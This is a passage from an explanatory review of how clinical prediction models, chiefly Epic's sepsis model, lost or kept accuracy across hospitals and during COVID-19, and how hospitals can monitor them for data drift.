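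*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* concludes from a similar decline that the model had learned clinicians' suspicion instead of physiology. Any model can be expected to perform somewhat worse early in an illness, when there is less information, but a fall to the level of guessing is hard to explain unless the model depended heavily on what clinicians did.

The model had this flaw before it left Epic, but moving it to a new hospital could make the flaw worse. If doctors there order antibiotics later, or for different patients, a model that relies on those orders will rank patients differently.

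### The same model at nine hospitals

Comparing hospitals under one definition gives better evidence of shift. Lyons and colleagues (2023) did this with more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network, from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained the results for each hospital:

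| Hospital | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |

At hospital A the model was barely better than guessing, and even its best results were below Epic's range. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Hospitals A and B account for much of the link with sepsis rates, since among the other seven the sepsis rate has little obvious relation to AUROC.

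A higher rate of sepsis does not by itself lower AUROC, so the patients must have differed in some other way. AUROC was probably lower because very ill patients without sepsis can have the same abnormal measurements as patients with it. Dutta and colleagues saw this pattern within a single hospital group, where AUROC for sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

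A hospital with sicker patients can have a lower AUROC even if the relation between records and sepsis is the same as elsewhere, because more pairs of patients are hard to tell apart. This is still distribution shift, and it makes the alerts less useful, but retraining may not help much if the records don't contain enough information to distinguish the patients.

Patel and colleagues combined the nine hospitals with two Michigan studies and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65. Nearly all of the variation between results came from real differences between sites or studies rather than chance, so 0.65 is a poor guide to how well the model performs at any particular hospital. The pooled data include 922,754 encounters but cover only one network and one university, and they leave out the study by Cull and colleagues.

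Results from Houston show how hard it is to tell which difference between sites matters. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. Within six hours of an alert, the model's sensitivity was 14.7% and 7.6% of alerts were correct. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

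Most of the patients were Hispanic or Black, and the researchers thought this had probably contributed to the poor results, but they did not compare the model's accuracy between racial groups. They also used a different definition of sepsis from Epic's. When they counted sepsis at any time in the visit instead of within six hours, the share of correct alerts for the same model and patients rose fourfold, to 31.4%.

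### Version 2 and local tuning

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses a different learning method and predicts sepsis as defined by the Sepsis-3 clinical definition. Hospitals can also tune the model on records of their own past patients, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters.

Andrew Wong, who led the Michigan study, also led a test of the replacement. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. Version 1, which ran in the background on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and did worse at every site. A difference in patients therefore cannot explain the improvement, but the test used the Sepsis-3 definition, which Epic had trained only version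 2 to predict.

The results for version 2 still varied between sites:

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Correct alerts at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median length of stay (days) | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

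Even after tuning, the same sepsis score did not mean the same thing at every hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to send alerts at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. Michigan would therefore miss more patients if it used Emory's threshold, and Emory's staff would receive more false alarms if they used Michigan's.

Emory and MetroHealth had the highest AUROCs. Their typical stays were very short, which suggests that many of their patients went home from the emergency department. Such patients are relatively easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the tuned model's AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Some of the variation between the four systems may therefore come from which patients were included in the test.

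The last row of the table resembles the treatment of ungradable photographs in Thailand. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. A hospital that processes blood tests slowly would have no usable score for many of its patients, regardless of the AUROC.

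Local tuning cannot explain all of the improvement, because Epic changed the learning method and the target at the same time. All four systems had tuned version 2, so Wong and colleagues could not compare it with an untuned copy. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested an untuned copy on 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.86, within the range of the tuned models, which suggests that much of the gain does not depend on tuning.

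That result used each patient's highest score, from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the whole stay for the others. Nurses and doctors receive alerts as they happen, so Tuttle and colleagues also checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours. By this measure, the model's AUROC was only 0.62, and it produced about 24 false alerts for every correct one. The tuned model at Mass General Brigham scored 0.84 with the same eight-hour window.

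Tuning may thus improve the timing of alerts more than it improves predictions of which patients will develop sepsis. The evidence is weak, because the studies involved different hospitals and calculated AUROC differently. A hospital could get a clearer answer by running tuned and untuned versions of the model on the same patients without showing staff the scores.

More accurate predictions may not improve care. Cull and colleagues found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after version 1's alerts began, but Dutta and colleagues warn that this may be because hospitals started to recognise milder cases. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether version 2 saved lives.

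Hospitals have been slow to replace the original model. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 healthcare organisations, with a total of 731 hospitals, using version 2 and more than 100 organisations still using version 1.

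## Models in use when COVID-19 changed the data

A hospital's patients can change after it starts using a model, and in spring 2020 they changed within weeks. Hospitals postponed planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. In *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report that telemedicine rose from almost no visits to 20% of visits at one large US cancer centre between March and May. Such changes altered the inputs to any model that used these patients' records. Outcome rates changed too, because many people with COVID-19 became gravely ill while others stayed away from hospitals.

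The pandemic also changed what some clinical signs meant. A fever that once suggested a bacterial infection could now come from a virus that was absent from every model's training data. This is concept shift if the model doesn't receive COVID-19 test results, because the same inputs can now indicate a different illness. If it does receive them, patients who test positive are a new kind of input.

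### The pause in sepsis alerts at Michigan

The University of Michigan paused its Epic Sepsis Model alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported a rise in alerts to what Karandeep Singh called "levels that felt untenable" (quoted in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, from IHPI, the university's health-policy institute).

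In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson and colleagues blame distribution shift for the pause. They attribute "spurious alerting" to changes in patients' demographic characteristics, and add that the pandemic fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the committee that switched the model off, so the account is close to first-hand. However, their letter gives no figures for how many alerts were false before and after the change.

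Four months later, Singh and other researchers published a more cautious account, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021). They counted the model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They used an alert threshold of 6, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case.

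| Days after first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 to −15 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 to 6 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 to 13 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 to 20 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 to 27 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 to 41 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first and fifth rows, the number of patients fell by 35%, alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The fall in patients could explain part of that rise. If the original 953 alerts had been spread over the fifth row's 6,634 patients, the share would have been 14%. By this calculation, the fall in patients explains about 5 points of the 11-point rise (calculated before rounding), and the extra alerts explain the other 6. Five points is an upper limit because the calculation assumes that none of the patients missing from the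 wards would have triggered an alert.

The two effects also came at different times. From the first week of COVID-19 to the third, the number of patients fell by 30% and alerts rose by only 13%. Over the next three weeks, alerts rose by 44% while the number of patients barely changed, so emptier wards can't explain the second increase.

Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts could have been false, as Finlayson and colleagues believed, or correct. COVID-19 can itself lead to sepsis, and more than a quarter of patients hospitalised with it in the first wave died or needed transfer to intensive care. Even correct alerts could have been a burden, since staff were already stretched and many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections.

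Most of Michigan's alerts were already false before the pandemic, so nurses might well have found a surge in alerts unmanageable even if the share of false ones had stayed the same. To find out whether the model became less accurate, someone would need to review the records of patients who triggered alerts in spring 2020 and compare the share who had sepsis with the share a year earlier. The pause was sensible either way, but it is an example of lost accuracy only if that share fell.

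### Retrospective tests in Germany

Researchers at a university hospital in Munich measured models' accuracy before and during the pandemic by testing them retrospectively on stored records. Clinicians were not using the models.

Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, trained models to predict deaths around the time of surgery using information available before the operation. In April and May 2020, emergencies rose from 18% to 23% of cases. The AUROC of a model built from decision trees fell from 0.951 before the pandemic to 0.914, then recovered to 0.944 by the second wave. Only 22 of the 2,251 first-wave patients died, so the estimate of 0.914 is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.871 to 0.957). The evidence that false alarms increased is clearer, as specificity fell from 93% to 89%.

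Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, trained 269 models at the same hospital. Their average AUROC fell from 0.92 in early 2020 to 0.87 in the first wave. The death rate stayed at about 1%, but the patients' ages, blood results and reasons for admission all changed. The researchers had tried to prepare the models for drift by giving recent data more weight, training only on the last six months of data, and rescaling the numerical inputs, but none of these methods prevented the decline. All 269 models were tested on the same 22 deaths, so their results are less independent than they may seem.

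Other models performed about as well during the pandemic as before it. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, retrospectively tested their own models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two other German hospitals. AUROC did not differ significantly between years for any of the six models. At one hospital, the sepsis model's AUROC was 0.974 in 2019 and 0.981 in 2020, and it flagged about 13% of patients in both years. At the other, the share of patients flagged for sepsis rose from 12% in 2018 to 17% in 2021, but the increase had begun before the pandemic.

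These results don't rule out a problem like Michigan's. The researchers scored each patient at the end of the hospital stay, when the record is most complete, and they compared whole years. A few weeks of poor performance in April 2020 could go unnoticed in an annual average.

### Two algorithms already in clinical use

Parikh and colleagues studied an algorithm that a cancer centre had used since January 2019. The algorithm estimates a patient's risk of dying within 180 days and prompts doctors to consider a conversation about future care if the risk is at least 10%. The share of visits it flagged fell from 34.7% before the pandemic to 28.2% by the second half of 2020, though overall mortality was similar. Among visits by patients who died within 180 days, the share it failed to flag rose from 41.0% to 57.5%.

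Missing blood tests are a likely reason. The share of visits with no recent test rose from 17.7% to 24.1%, and the average predicted risk was 1.5% for those visits, compared with 14.0% for the rest. Before the pandemic, a patient without recent tests was probably healthier than most, but in 2020 the patient might have just stayed at home. The journal version of the study, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), found no marked decline in the model's overall ability to rank patients by risk (discrimination). A model can keep ranking patients fairly well while its scores drop below the level that triggers a prompt.

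This failure is harder to notice than Michigan's, where nurses complained about too many alerts, because a doctor who receives no prompt has no reason to report a problem.

The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm that estimates the risk of death or hospital admission within 90 days for more than 5 million veterans. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated its scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 and counted the top tenth of veterans as high risk. The positive predictive value of that label fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, while AUROC remained stable.

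Over the same period, the share of veterans who died or were hospitalized fell from 3.76% to 2.97%. If the algorithm ranked veterans as well as before, this alone would reduce the positive predictive value from 18.3% to 14.5% (18.3 × 2.97 / 3.76), almost the whole decline. Kolla and colleagues also found large changes in inputs such as clinic visits and telehealth, but retraining the algorithm without the inputs they had linked to drift did not make the decline smaller.

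Kolla and colleagues associate the decline with the pandemic, but something else probably caused much of it. The positive predictive value had already dropped to 15.7% for the December 2019 scores, and COVID-19 had little time to affect their 90-day outcomes, which ran only until March 2020.

### Credit and other models at UK banks

The Bank of England surveyed 26 banks in August 2020, and around 35% of them (about nine) reported that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models. The 26 banks held about 88% of UK bank assets, according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021).

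Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, think the likely causes of the problems banks reported with their machine learning models were rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, in which lenders let borrowers reduce or delay payments. Forbearance could have changed what a missed payment meant. Before 2020 it suggested that the borrower was in difficulty, but during the pandemic the lender might have agreed to it. Banks also had to recalibrate traditional models, so the problem was not limited to machine learning. The paper's survey relied on the banks' own reports and did not measure how much accuracy the models lost.

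### How to monitor a model for drift

Monitoring usually starts with the inputs, because they are available immediately. One method is to train a second model to distinguish recent inputs from those used in development. If it does better than chance on examples kept out of its training, the two sets differ. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) tested this method on retinal photographs with simulated shifts. With 1,000 photographs the method reliably detected a change in image quality, but it needed more than 30,000 to detect a change in the balance of men and women.

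The next step is to compare predictions with outcomes, which can take months to arrive. The cancer centre had to wait until October to fully check a prediction made in April 2020. In the meantime, a hospital can track how many alerts its model produces.

A common rule for when to investigate is to set limits based on normal variation and raise an alarm when a measure crosses them. In the 24-hospital study, the share of patients with sepsis alerts stayed at 9% or 10% for the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case. It reached 15% in the third week of the pandemic, so a limit on this share could have prompted a review before Michigan's pause in the fourth week. However, an individual hospital's figures would be noisier than this combined average.

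Monitoring limits that are too tight waste staff time. A statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every day on unchanged data, would produce about 18 false alarms a year. With more sensible limits, monitoring can also reassure staff that a tool still works. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a blood-culture tool for a year from October 2021. The tool's accuracy stayed within the limits even though the patients included 328 COVID-19 cases and the training data had none.

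Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues argue in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that the right response to an alarm depends on what has changed. Pausing the model is quick and easy to reverse, but staff lose its correct alerts along with the false ones. Recalibration adjusts the predicted probabilities and can be appropriate when the outcome becomes more or less common. It would not have changed which veterans were labeled high risk, because standard methods keep patients in the same order of risk and the label always goes to the top tenth.

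Retraining can fit the model to new relations between inputs and outcomes, but it requires data on recent outcomes and may also fit the model to patterns that soon disappear. In Munich, Andonov and colleagues added first-wave patients to the training data and tested the new models on patients from June to September 2020. The retrained decision-tree model's AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.931 for the original. A neural network did much worse, at 0.747 compared with 0.907.

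Andonov and colleagues concluded that hospitals should avoid retraining too early. That advice is reasonable, but first-wave patients made up only about 2% of the new training data. The retrained neural network also performed worse on its own validation data, which came almost entirely from before the pandemic. Some of the drop in performance may therefore have come from the retraining process rather than from the new patients.

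### Drift detection at seven Toronto hospitals

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitoring system that doesn't have to wait for outcomes, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. A neural network trained on data from 2010 to 2018 predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The researchers then simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020.

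The researchers' detector compares predictions for recent patients with those for earlier ones and reports a shift if they differ by more than chance would explain. It found no shift when the researchers treated the pandemic as a single period. When they checked 14 days at a time, it found shifts in April 2020, during Ontario's first wave and lockdown.

The detector also found shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. When these shifts occurred, AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The detector found no shift when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, although Finlayson and colleagues list this change as an example of dataset shift. Perhaps the new test had little effect on the network's predictions.

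Subasri and colleagues also retrained the network when the detector reported a shift, and found that this worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule or leaving the network unchanged. The reported gain in AUROC of 0.44 over the unchanged network during the pandemic is hard to believe and may be a misprint. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged network would have scored at most 0.56, yet the paper reports 0.75 to 0.87 for various groups of diagnoses. Retraining may well have helped, but its benefit is uncertain until someone tests it in a working hospital.

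A detected shift does not always make a model less accurate. The model may not rely on what changed, or the new patients may be easier to assess. When Subasri and colleagues moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older but rose by 0.07 for younger patients. Another measure of accuracy fell for both groups.

With enough data, a shift detector can also pick up differences that hardly matter. On the retinal photographs that Koch and colleagues used, the eye disease model was 94% accurate for women and 93% for men. If a clinic began to screen mostly men, a sufficiently sensitive shift detector would raise an alarm even though the model's accuracy had barely changed.
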